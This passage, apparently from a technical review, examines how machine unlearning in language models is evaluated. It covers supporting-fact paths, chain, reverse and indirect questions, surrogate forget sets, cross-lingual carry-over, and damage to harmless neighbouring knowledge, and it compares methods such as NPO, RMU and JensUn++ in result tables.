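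The result also depends on the entropy threshold. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence, weaker supports dropped out and unlearning looked more successful. They argue for including the weaker supports because several uncertain clues can together reveal the deleted fact. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since its ratings for 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. However, both the judge and the students sometimes overlooked paths.

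Another objection is that knowledge graphs are incomplete. Wu and colleagues used invented families partly because real graphs have gaps, such as listing country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. A fact missing from the graph can hide a way to infer the deleted one, so gaps will mostly make unlearning look deeper than it is. Errors can have the opposite effect, because the judge treats everything in the subgraph as true, and one of the model's false beliefs can create a path that doesn't help recover the deleted fact.

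### Why a random sample leaves the supports in place

Suppose a target has five separate supporting paths of two facts each, and the forget set is a random 5% of the facts stored in the model. The chance that the set contains at least one fact from a given path is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The chance that it breaks all five paths is 0.0975⁵, or about one in 110,000. Real paths often share facts, which makes breaking all of them more likely, but random sampling is still no more likely to pick a supporting fact than any other.

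The unlearning method could still stop the model from working out a deleted fact if it also made the model forget the supporting facts. The experiments on invented authors found no sign that forgetting spread between facts about the same person.

Testing each sampled fact by itself doesn't show whether the supports survive or whether they still imply the target. If the experimenter divided all the facts at random, most of the supports are in the retain set, where the model gains points for knowing them. The evaluation would then count Camila's marriage as successfully preserved knowledge and her child as successfully deleted knowledge, even though knowing about the marriage helps the model work out who the child is.

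An entity-level forget set does better here because it covers everything about Camila, including her marriage. But it may miss the marriage where it appears as a fact about someone else, for example that Xavier's wife is Camila.

### Does the model draw the inference itself?

A model that knows two facts may never combine them. This objection partly applies to Wei and colleagues, because o4-mini does the reasoning for much smaller models. Their score measures what a capable reader could conclude from a model's answers, not what the model would state on its own. But what a reader could conclude also matters to a developer who wants to keep knowledge from users.

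Questions that require several facts test the model's own reasoning more directly. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) deleted facts that serve as links in a chain. For example, a model that has forgotten who wrote *The Salt Road* should also fail to say where the book's author was born. After NPO with retain training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but its accuracy on questions whose chains ran through those facts fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. Larger forget sets lowered accuracy on these questions further, but also lowered it on chains that should have survived, which suggests general damage. Choi, Park and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether such chains should be forgotten. Their test also goes from the deleted fact to its consequences, while deep unlearning concerns whether the deleted fact can be deduced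 from other facts.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) presents a benchmark with both chain questions and reversed questions. For example, "Which country has Paris as its capital?" reverses "What is the capital of France?" The forget set contained only direct questions. The table shows results on facts from Wikidata. In the first three columns of figures, 0 means the answers fully match the reference and 1 means they share nothing with it. The last column measures how well the model still answers unrelated questions about the same subjects, where 1 is the best score.

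| Model and method | Direct | Reversed | Chain | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

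On Llama 3, testing only direct questions would have overstated what NPO removed, since the model still answered most of the reversed questions. After NPO, Mistral answered almost none of the chain questions. But it had done poorly on them before any unlearning, apparently because it often failed to combine facts it knew separately. Failure on chain questions is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting in such a model.

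NEDS, the method Dahal and colleagues propose, combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on closely related facts, which is meant to protect them. Its near-perfect chain scores are therefore a little puzzling as evidence of deep unlearning. They show that the model stopped giving the expected answers, but nobody checked whether the facts supporting each target were gone.

The benchmark also includes common-sense associations, such as what people use an object for. On Llama 3, Dahal and colleagues found these harder to remove than encyclopaedic facts, and gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect. They suggest that common-sense knowledge is more deeply embedded in the model. This fits the earlier finding that facts which appear often in training data survive unlearning better. Common-sense questions also tend to have several valid answers, and a model that switched from one to another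 would seem to have forgotten the first, which should make these associations look easier to remove. The comparison covers only one model, however, and gradient ascent also did poorly on the encyclopaedic facts.

In more recent results, combining facts sometimes gets around unlearning, but a chain question isn't automatically a harder test than a direct one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the relative fall in accuracy on direct questions and on six kinds of reasoning question, using six unlearning methods on three models. On simple chains, the fall was smaller than on direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model and larger in the other eight. A smaller fall was more common on questions answered by ruling out alternatives. With NPO on Qwen3-32B, for instance, accuracy fell by 58.9% on direct questions and by only 15.9% on this type.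 These questions may be easier to guess, though, if they list the candidates.

### Cutting the supporting paths

If a model can still work out a deleted fact from its supports, a developer can add those supports to the forget set. Adding all of them has significant drawbacks, as the September 2026 paper *Making LLMs Truly Forget* found with facts from the Harry Potter novels. In one of its examples, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from both being children of Arthur and Molly.

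The paper's method, DUMIC, first searches the model for facts that connect the target's subject and object, then has another model check that each path supports the target. Finally, it selects a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every path. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to select facts with lower confidence.

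The researchers tested this on the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the path's confidence, where a path's confidence is the lowest confidence among its facts. They average these scores over the paths for each target, then over targets. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term.

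| Model | Forget set | Examples | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supports found | 616 | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 84.4% |
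| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 19.6% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the extra forgetting with far fewer added facts. Adding 136 facts to the 100 targets was enough to include at least one fact from each of the 2,618 paths the search had found. Removing a small number of supporting facts can therefore be enough, provided someone knows which ones to remove. Part of the gain came from having more training examples, but with forget sets of equal size the minimum cut still scored between 0.03 and 0.17 higher across five methods, though it also damaged some nearby knowledge.

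Gradient ascent on all the supports gave Gemma a perfect path score of 1.000. But the model also gave none of its former answers to nearby questions and scored zero on a reasoning test, so it had stopped working properly. Its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the collapse.

Some methods had path scores around 0.8 on Qwen even when only the targets were unlearned. Forgetting seems to have spread to the supports, contrary to the results on invented authors. But the researchers had picked the best-connected facts in one fictional world as targets, so some may have been supports for others. The advantage may not extend to requests to forget more scattered facts.

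The search also misses some paths. It found supporting paths for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, although the reference graph had paths for all of them. DUMIC's average path score over the five methods also fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The researchers suggest the search may have missed more of the paths for the additional targets. A hazardous domain probably involves far more than 200 facts.

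### From family trees to hazardous subjects

None of the studies cited here tested deep unlearning on hazardous material. They used invented families, encyclopaedic facts, common-sense associations and the Harry Potter novels. WMDP scores don't show whether deep unlearning works on hazardous material either, because WMDP has no questions designed to require several linked facts, as Qian and colleagues point out in their comparison of benchmarks.

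It is unclear how far the results apply to technical knowledge, much of which consists of procedures and explanations that fit badly into triples. Wei and colleagues limit their framework mainly to relational facts. But explanations also support one another. The advice to bake bread with steam follows from three facts: steam keeps a surface moist, a moist surface stays soft for longer, and a loaf stops expanding once its crust has set. The first two aren't specific to bread. A forget set of baking articles might not include them separately, and most people would want the model to keep them.

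Broad suppression makes the outcome harder to predict. A model that produces gibberish whenever a text mentions loaves or crusts might fail to supply the third fact, and then it couldn't complete the explanation while the suppression lasted. But it would probably still explain how steam affects surfaces. The model would score low on a quiz that tests baking facts one by one, but the score wouldn't show how much of the explanation someone could rebuild from what the model still knows.

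## Does forgetting carry over to related material outside the forget set?

A low score on the forget set shows mainly that the unlearning method did what it was designed to do, and is only weak evidence that the model has forgotten the rest of the forget target. A similar problem arises when models learn. A model that labels all its training photographs correctly may have memorised them, so researchers test it on photographs it hasn't seen. If someone unlearns 500 articles about sourdough, the equivalent test needs facts about sourdough that the articles don't contain. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, point out that unlearning has no natural test set like this, because the forget set is usually all the related material anyone has.

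Rewording the forget set doesn't solve this, because ten rewordings of a question about how warm a starter should be still test only that fact. They can show when a model has lost only one wording, but they often add very little. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote three rewordings of each question and used only the original wording for unlearning. On the facts to be forgotten, scores on the rewordings were between 3.7 percentage points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the originals. Wording mattered more for the facts the model was supposed to keep, where the gap reached 20.7 points. A test that uses only the training questions can therefore also overstate what the model has retained.

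### When is a random split a fair test?

An obvious remedy is to divide the target facts at random and test on a part that the tester has kept separate. This works only if nobody could guess the separate facts from the others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test around this condition. They count the answer to a question as removed when

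I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, U(θ) is the parameters afterwards, and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the parameters after perfect unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

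Deeb and Roger randomly divide the facts into an accessible group, which the tester may use, and a held-out group. Knowing the accessible facts should not help anyone guess the held-out ones, so a model that gets those right more often than chance must have kept some knowledge of them. In 2024, they found that the methods they tested mostly hid knowledge learned in pretraining instead of removing it.

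Independence is easiest to achieve with invented facts. One of Deeb and Roger's datasets pairs random names with random years of birth. To check that these facts were independent, they taught the accessible ones to a model that knew none of the birth years. The model then answered at most 31.2% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This is close to chance, which suggests that learning the accessible facts helped very little with the held-out ones.

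Questions about real subjects had to be split more carefully. For MMLU, the researchers sorted its subjects into ten broad categories and held out a whole category. They also filtered WMDP, because some of its questions relied on the same piece of information and others tested skills. If they had split the original questions randomly, a tester could have learned an answer from the accessible half and mistaken it for knowledge the model had kept.

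A random split works for isolated facts such as birthdays, but not for family relationships, where a held-out fact may follow from facts in the other half. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't suit capabilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent parts. A hazardous domain probably includes a lot of knowledge that is also hard to divide.

A test of carry-over needs material related to the forget set but outside it. Even a sound split of this type doesn't provide that, because the held-out facts in their experiments were part of the forget set and were withheld only from the tester. If the facts really are independent, there is also no reason to expect unlearning one stranger's birthday to remove another's.

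### Surrogate forget sets

Jia and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels, leaving its fan fiction out of the forget set. They ran a membership test on sentences from that fan fiction. Sentences further from the novel in the model's internal representations appeared less forgotten.

Most forget sets don't come with fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues designed a procedure that writes a *surrogate forget set*, a collection of new sentences that a model could have learned from the forget set but that don't appear in it. It works roughly as follows:

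1. Train a copy of the original model further on the forget set.
2. Have the model continue sentences from the forget set, then rephrase the results repeatedly. Favour wording that the further-trained copy finds likely, and push the sentences away from the forget set in the model's representations.
3. Keep a sentence only if the extra training made it clearly more probable. This is the evidence that it is related to the forget set.
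4. Drop it if the original model finds it unnatural, or if it is too close to the forget set. The average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours there must be more than 1.5 times the usual distance between forget sentences.

They made surrogate sets of 100 sentences for a novel, a collection of toxic comments and WMDP's biology corpus. For each of three models and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, they compared seven measures of forgetting on the surrogate and forget sets:

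gap = (mean score on the surrogate set − mean score on the forget set) ÷ pooled standard deviation

A positive gap means that the surrogate set looks less forgotten than the forget set. The researchers called a measure inconsistent if the gap exceeded 0.5 in either direction, which happened in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). Each of the first seven rows below shows how many of the six combinations of model and method were inconsistent. "Reversed" means that the surrogate set looked more forgotten.

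| Measure | Novel | Toxic comments | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Membership test (zlib) | 4 | 2 (both reversed) | 6 (all reversed) |
| Membership test (Min-K%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Membership test (Min-K%++) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Exact recall | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ease of relearning | 4 | 1 | 4 (1 reversed) |
| Prediction from an earlier layer | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 42 | 38 | 17 | 22 (7 reversed) |

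For the novel, unlearning nearly always looked more successful when tested on the forget set than on the surrogate set, often by more than one standard deviation. The gap persisted when the researchers repeated one of the unlearning runs with four random seeds. The evidence for the hazardous corpus is much weaker. Only 15 of the 42 comparisons showed a clear overstatement, while seven showed the reverse and 20 showed no large gap. Six of the seven reversals came from the zlib test, which adjusts for how compressible a text is, so a difference in style could have caused them.

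Jia and colleagues describe the surrogate sets as a way to prove a measure unreliable, which takes only one clear counterexample. Finding no gap wouldn't show that a measure is reliable. These gaps also don't estimate how much knowledge remains, because the procedure looks for sentences far from the forget set, and the gaps generally shrank when Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance requirement.

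The surrogate sentences also may not contain knowledge from the forget set. Training on a fantasy novel should make most fantasy prose more probable, even prose unrelated to its plot. Jia and colleagues partly address this by grouping sentences from all 12 novels by topic. About 90% of the surrogate sentences fell into groups dominated by the unlearned novel, so they resemble that book more than the others. But Jia and colleagues made no comparison with a model that had never been trained on it. Such a model might also assign fairly high probability to many of these sentences, in which case a high score wouldn't mean that unlearning had failed.

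### Several routes to the same fact

Questions with definite answers avoid some of this ambiguity. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark with four topics to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, with three questions about each.

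A *direct question* names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A *reverse question* gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An *indirect question* identifies the topic by context instead of by name, such as how far into the flight the January 1986 disaster occurred. Every question also has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version reveals it.

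To see what a narrower test would miss, Peleg and colleagues ran two experiments in unlearning the Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. The first used a version of SUITE cut down to match the design of an older benchmark. Its training data contain only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions about related events. The second used SUITE's full training data, which add reverse questions and a wider range of retain questions. Indirect questions appear only in the test.

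The table gives the percentage of facts the model still knew, followed by its accuracy on the questions it was meant to keep answering. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to decline questions about the topic, and JensUn++ is the version Peleg and colleagues propose.

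| Method | Direct (older data) | Direct or indirect (older data) | Any form (older data) | Any form (SUITE data) | Retained (older data) | Retained (SUITE data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 36 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
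| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With the older data, the model seemed to know only 4% of the facts after RMU when the test used direct questions. The figure rose to 80% when indirect questions were added and to 100% with all three forms. For GradDiff, the corresponding figures were 0%, 12% and 16%. The test covered 25 facts, so the count rose from one to 25 for RMU and from zero to four for GradDiff.

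The indirect questions are stronger evidence than the reverse questions, because every reverse question about this topic has the same kind of answer. A model might name the Challenger whenever a question describes a shuttle accident, without knowing the detail in the question. Scoring by the worst case also gives the model many chances to guess correctly. Still, JensUn++ reduced the score to 4% under the same rules, so guessing can't explain all of the high scores.

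RMU's behaviour on harmless questions suggests why it failed. Peleg and colleagues asked the model ten questions that contained the word "Challenger" but were unrelated to the disaster, such as which carmaker sells a car of that name. After RMU, the model answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote the word without its capital letter, the model gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. RMU had apparently taught the model to produce gibberish in response to one particular word, and most of the facts were still available when a question left that word out.

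This result fits the earlier evidence from WMDP that RMU suppresses a subject's vocabulary. The result comes from one small model and one topic, so we can't assume that RMU leaves the same share of knowledge when it unlearns a large technical corpus. But it shows that RMU can score near-perfectly on direct questions even when the model has forgotten hardly anything.

SUITE varies how well the questions cover a fixed list of facts. It doesn't compare random forget sets with concept-level ones, so its results can't show how much the sampling of facts matters.

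### How far does the damage spread?

Over-forgetting is harder to test than under-forgetting because the model has to keep everything outside the target, which nobody can list in full. Peleg and colleagues therefore sort their retain questions into 16 *retain tiers*, from closest to most distant. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers facts about the shuttle other than the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 is the Columbia disaster, tier 10 is the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and tier 15 is the International Space Station. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, so they show whether protection extends to topics absent from training.

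Three other groups of retain questions test for different kinds of damage. Questions in the first group copy the form of a forget question, for example by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Those in the second share a word with the topic, such as a question about the depth of the ocean at Challenger Deep. The third group tests general knowledge.

The original model answered 86% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and after unlearning with the older data, every model except GradDiff's scored between 84% and 88%. On tier 0, however, accuracy fell from 44% to 16% with NPO, 12% with PDU and 0% with the other four methods. Even JensUn++ made the model decline to say when the shuttle first flew. The older data had no examples of harmless questions about the shuttle, and so gave little indication of where the forget target ended.

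A language model proposed the tiers and the researchers checked them by hand, but the order is a matter of judgement and sometimes surprising. The Hindenburg disaster (tier 8) is ranked closer to the Challenger than the Hubble Space Telescope (tier 12) is, although a space shuttle carried Hubble into orbit. If damage doesn't decline steadily from tier to tier, that could be due to the ordering as much as the unlearning method.

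### Training data that mark the boundary

Training on SUITE's full data improved unlearning for every method except RMU. NPO went from leaving 96% of the facts to leaving 12%, and GradDiff preserved much more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. The improvement on reverse questions is unsurprising, since the training now included them. But the share of facts revealed by direct or indirect questions also fell, from 28% to 12% for NPO and from 12% to 4% for GradDiff, even though the training did not include indirect questions. For RMU, that share fell only from 80% to 68%, and reverse questions still revealed nearly all the facts. The strongest RMU setting in the search still left 76% of the facts, while accuracy on retain questions dropped to 18.8%.

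Better data probably don't account for the whole improvement, because Peleg and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset. GradDiff's learning rate, for instance, was ten times higher with the older data, which may explain some of the damage to the model's retained knowledge.

The arrangement of the examples also mattered. Peleg and colleagues normally pair each forget question with a retain question of the same form. Without this pairing, GradDiff left 40% of the facts instead of 4%, and PDU left 72% instead of 36%. The effect was larger than the one MELU had from keeping related examples about people together, but both results suggest that methods work better when similar forget and retain examples appear side by side.

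When the researchers unlearned all four topics one after another, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3.5 9B. Adding unfamiliar versions of the direct questions, including French and Spanish translations and scrambled wording, raised the share of known facts by no more than two points for any method. The reverse and indirect questions had already revealed most of the facts that these versions could reveal. JensUn++ still did worst on Tier 0, where it lost between 3 and 9 points.

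### From one language to another

SUITE pools its French and Spanish questions with other variants, so it can't show how well forgetting carries over between languages. Shao and colleagues designed CLLPU to test this. The benchmark pairs each target topic with a similar neighbour that unlearning should not affect. Hurricane Helene, for example, is paired with Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic hurricane from 2024. Each fact about the target has a counterpart of the same type about the neighbour, such as the damage each storm caused. CLLPU has 800 of these matched pairs, with questions in ten languages.

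All the topics are more recent than Llama 3.1, so Shao and colleagues first taught the facts to Llama 3.1 8B in all ten languages. They then ran each unlearning method in one language at a time and tested the model in all ten. The table shows overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 1, averaged over the languages used for unlearning. SimNPO is the simplified variant of NPO used in the song and book experiments.

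| Model | Target, same language | Target, other languages | Neighbour, same language | Neighbour, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Retrained without the targets | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| GradDiff | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

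Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over only partly to other languages, because scores on the target facts are higher there than in the language used for unlearning. This is less worrying given that the retrained model, which had never learned the target facts, still scored 0.208. All the unlearned models scored below that in other languages too, so on average unlearning had lowered their scores further than retraining would have.

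Scores varied widely between languages, which the average does not show. When GradDiff unlearned the facts in Bengali, the model still scored 0.519 on them in English, but when GradDiff unlearned them in English, the model scored only 0.009 in Bengali. Testing only in Bengali after the Bengali unlearning would have missed the English result.

Over-forgetting was the more consistent problem. NPO kept the score on neighbouring facts almost unchanged in the language used for unlearning, where the model had retain examples to train on. In the other nine languages, the score on the same facts fell to 0.391, about half its original level. After unlearning in English, tests only in English would show that the model had lost Hurricane Helene and kept Hurricane Milton, but would miss that it had lost much of both in other languages.

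In a second set of experiments, none of the six methods confined forgetting to a single language. Even in the best case, the target score in the other languages fell from 0.807 to 0.179. As in earlier experiments, a general test did not reveal most of the damage to neighbouring knowledge. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on a multilingual reading test only from 80.9% to 78.7%, but it lowered the score on neighbouring facts in the language used for unlearning from 0.827 to 0.078.

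These results may not hold for knowledge from pretraining. The model learned every fact in CLLPU from matching questions in ten languages, whereas most real subjects have far more text in some languages than in others. The model also learned these facts recently, during fine-tuning, which tends to make them easier to remove.

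## Does the model keep the harmless uses of the same knowledge?

A general exam is a poor test of whether a model keeps the harmless uses of the same knowledge, because few of its questions are close to the forget target. Suppose a model is meant to forget bread but loses everything it knows about baking. If baking makes up 1% of the exam and accuracy on those questions falls from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing, the overall score falls by only 0.35 percentage points. The unlearning looks selective even though the model has also lost harmless knowledge, such as how to make a birthday cake.

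Published scores for RMU on WMDP show a similar pattern, as Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*. The model's accuracy on all of MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on the virology questions, about what guessing would give, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Some of this loss may have been intended, since a question in a retain set can depend on knowledge that the method was supposed to remove. They warn that benchmarks rarely specify which questions those are. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed, 82% scored forgetting and retention on separate sets of questions.

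### Safe questions from the same field

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with *boundary questions*, which are safe but close to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2 identified 25 categories in WMDP's biology questions and 25 in its cybersecurity questions. It then wrote four harmless questions of similar technical depth for each category, for a total of 100 per domain.

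The table shows percent accuracy for Zephyr-7B after biology unlearning. The OrthoGrad method removes the part of each forget update that would affect the retain examples.

| Method | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | MMLU school and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
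| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |

RMU lowered the model's score by about one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the boundary questions. Even MMLU's biology questions didn't measure most of the damage, since the score on them fell by only about three points.

The methods lowered scores on safe questions nearly as much as on hazardous ones. After correction for guessing, RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 84% on WMDP's biology questions and by 70% on the boundary questions. Diamant and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, and in all ten combinations of model and method, the percentage lost on safe biology questions was within 14 points of the percentage lost on hazardous ones. In cybersecurity, ELM lowered Llama's score more on the safe questions (82%) than on the hazardous ones (74%).

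The original models' scores are suspiciously high, though. Zephyr answered 98% of supposedly expert-level questions correctly, but only 72% of MMLU's school and college biology questions. In questions written by a language model, the right option may stand out, for instance by its length or detail. A lower score on such questions after unlearning would then show that the model can no longer read a technical question sensibly, rather than that it has lost expert knowledge. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions. Where Diamant and colleagues chose a method's settings themselves, they weighed WMDP scores against MMLU scores, so the choice did nothing to protect nearby knowledge.

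Open-ended questions have no options to give anything away, and they revealed similar losses. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for *knowledge holes*. A question reveals one if it meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set does not contain the answer.

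One test of RMU used 105 harmless questions that a language model wrote about keywords from WMDP's biology corpus. Questions that the corpus could help answer were excluded. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 45.7% of the questions, usually for gibberish or an incomplete answer, while the original model never got that grade. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

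Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7% on a set of 75 questions. They trained another model to find questions that the unlearned model answered badly and kept only those with the worst answers, so a rate near 100% was almost guaranteed. The search proves that the unlearned model fails on some questions, including one as general as how virology relates to other sciences, but the rate for ordinary questions could be far lower.

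### Questions that mix forget and retain material

A user may ask about forgotten and retained knowledge in the same message. Thaker and colleagues built such messages in 2024 by joining a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, as it should.

The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors declined the whole message. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget questions, failed to recognise the pair as a forget question and answered both. Gradient ascent scored about the same whether or not the questions came in pairs, but its answers about retained authors were worse even when the questions came separately.

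BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to four datasets. It scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the original model's answer to a retain question reappears in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.311 when the retain question was asked alone and 0.142 when it followed a question about Harry Potter. Adding a forget question also lowered the score from 0.191 to 0.053 after NPO on RWKU's famous people, and from 0.234 to 0.056 after gradient ascent on WMDP.

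Some of this fall may not be due to unlearning. Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's score on combined questions, which might also have been lower. In a published example, the original model explained Euler's theorem in different words when the question came second, which lowers the score. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is far from perfect.

Thaker and colleagues also replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a frequent term from WMDP's biology corpus, as in the earlier experiment on random perturbations. This lowered the RMU model's accuracy by 28% across MMLU, while the original model generally did better, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. BLUR repeated the test with terms drawn from a long list. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but accuracy after gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB changed by less than two points.

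The result for NPO conflicts with the large losses in the random-perturbations experiment. That experiment used a single frequent term, while many of BLUR's terms are probably rarer, and the strength of the unlearning may also have differed. RMU is the only method that failed in all three tests.

Some questions can't be split into a part the model should forget and a part it should keep. For example, it is unclear whether a model that has forgotten how to bake bread should still be able to say if someone with coeliac disease can eat rye bread. Hu and colleagues raise this difficulty, but BLUR mostly avoids it by joining two questions that each clearly test either knowledge to forget or knowledge to keep.

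### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) addresses that difficulty by organising the data around dual-use concepts. It criticises existing forget and retain sets as "typically random, disjoint subsets of facts". This describes TOFU and the news half of MUSE fairly well, but it fits WMDP less well, because WMDP's forget and retain texts come from different sources rather than a random split. The paper's narrower criticism is more convincing. It says that existing benchmarks don't pair forget and retain material on the same concept used with different intent. RWKU's neighbouring facts and SUITE's retain tiers vary how close a topic is to the target, but not what someone wants the knowledge for.

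ConceptGuard has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts, the most frequent being cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103). Kale and Harris built it as follows:

1. They took harmful answers by GPT-3.5 from an existing dataset.
2. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a concept that also has benign uses. It left out inherently malicious subjects.
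3. Two annotators merged narrow concepts into broader ones.
4. For each harmful example, GPT-5 wrote a benign question on the same concept and an answer of similar length and detail.

With a harmless subject, the concept might be fermentation, the use to forget might be making bread, and the use to keep might be making yoghurt. The main score is *contextual separation*:

separation for concept c = average helpfulness on benign questions about c − average harmfulness on harmful questions about c

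contextual separation = sum over all concepts of (share of questions that concern c × separation for c)

A language model grades helpfulness and harmfulness from 0 to 1. If a model scored 0.6 on yoghurt and 0.2 on bread, the separation would be 0.4. The separation would be 0 if a model answered both equally well or produced only gibberish.

Every concept has as many benign questions as harmful ones, so the headline score, a weighted sum, equals overall helpfulness minus overall harmfulness, a redundancy Kale and Harris acknowledge. The score would therefore stay the same if someone shuffled the pairs among the concepts. The pairing affects what the models learn and allows a score for each concept, but it isn't used to calculate the headline score.

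Kale and Harris trained four models on both the harmful and benign halves of the data, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. For two of the models, they also trained a *retain-only* reference on just the benign half and a *refusal* reference on the benign half plus short refusals of the harmful prompts. UNDIAL trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own output in which the forget text is less likely.

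| Model state | Qwen 2.5 3B: harm | Help | Separation | Llama 3.1 8B: harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
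| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal reference | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

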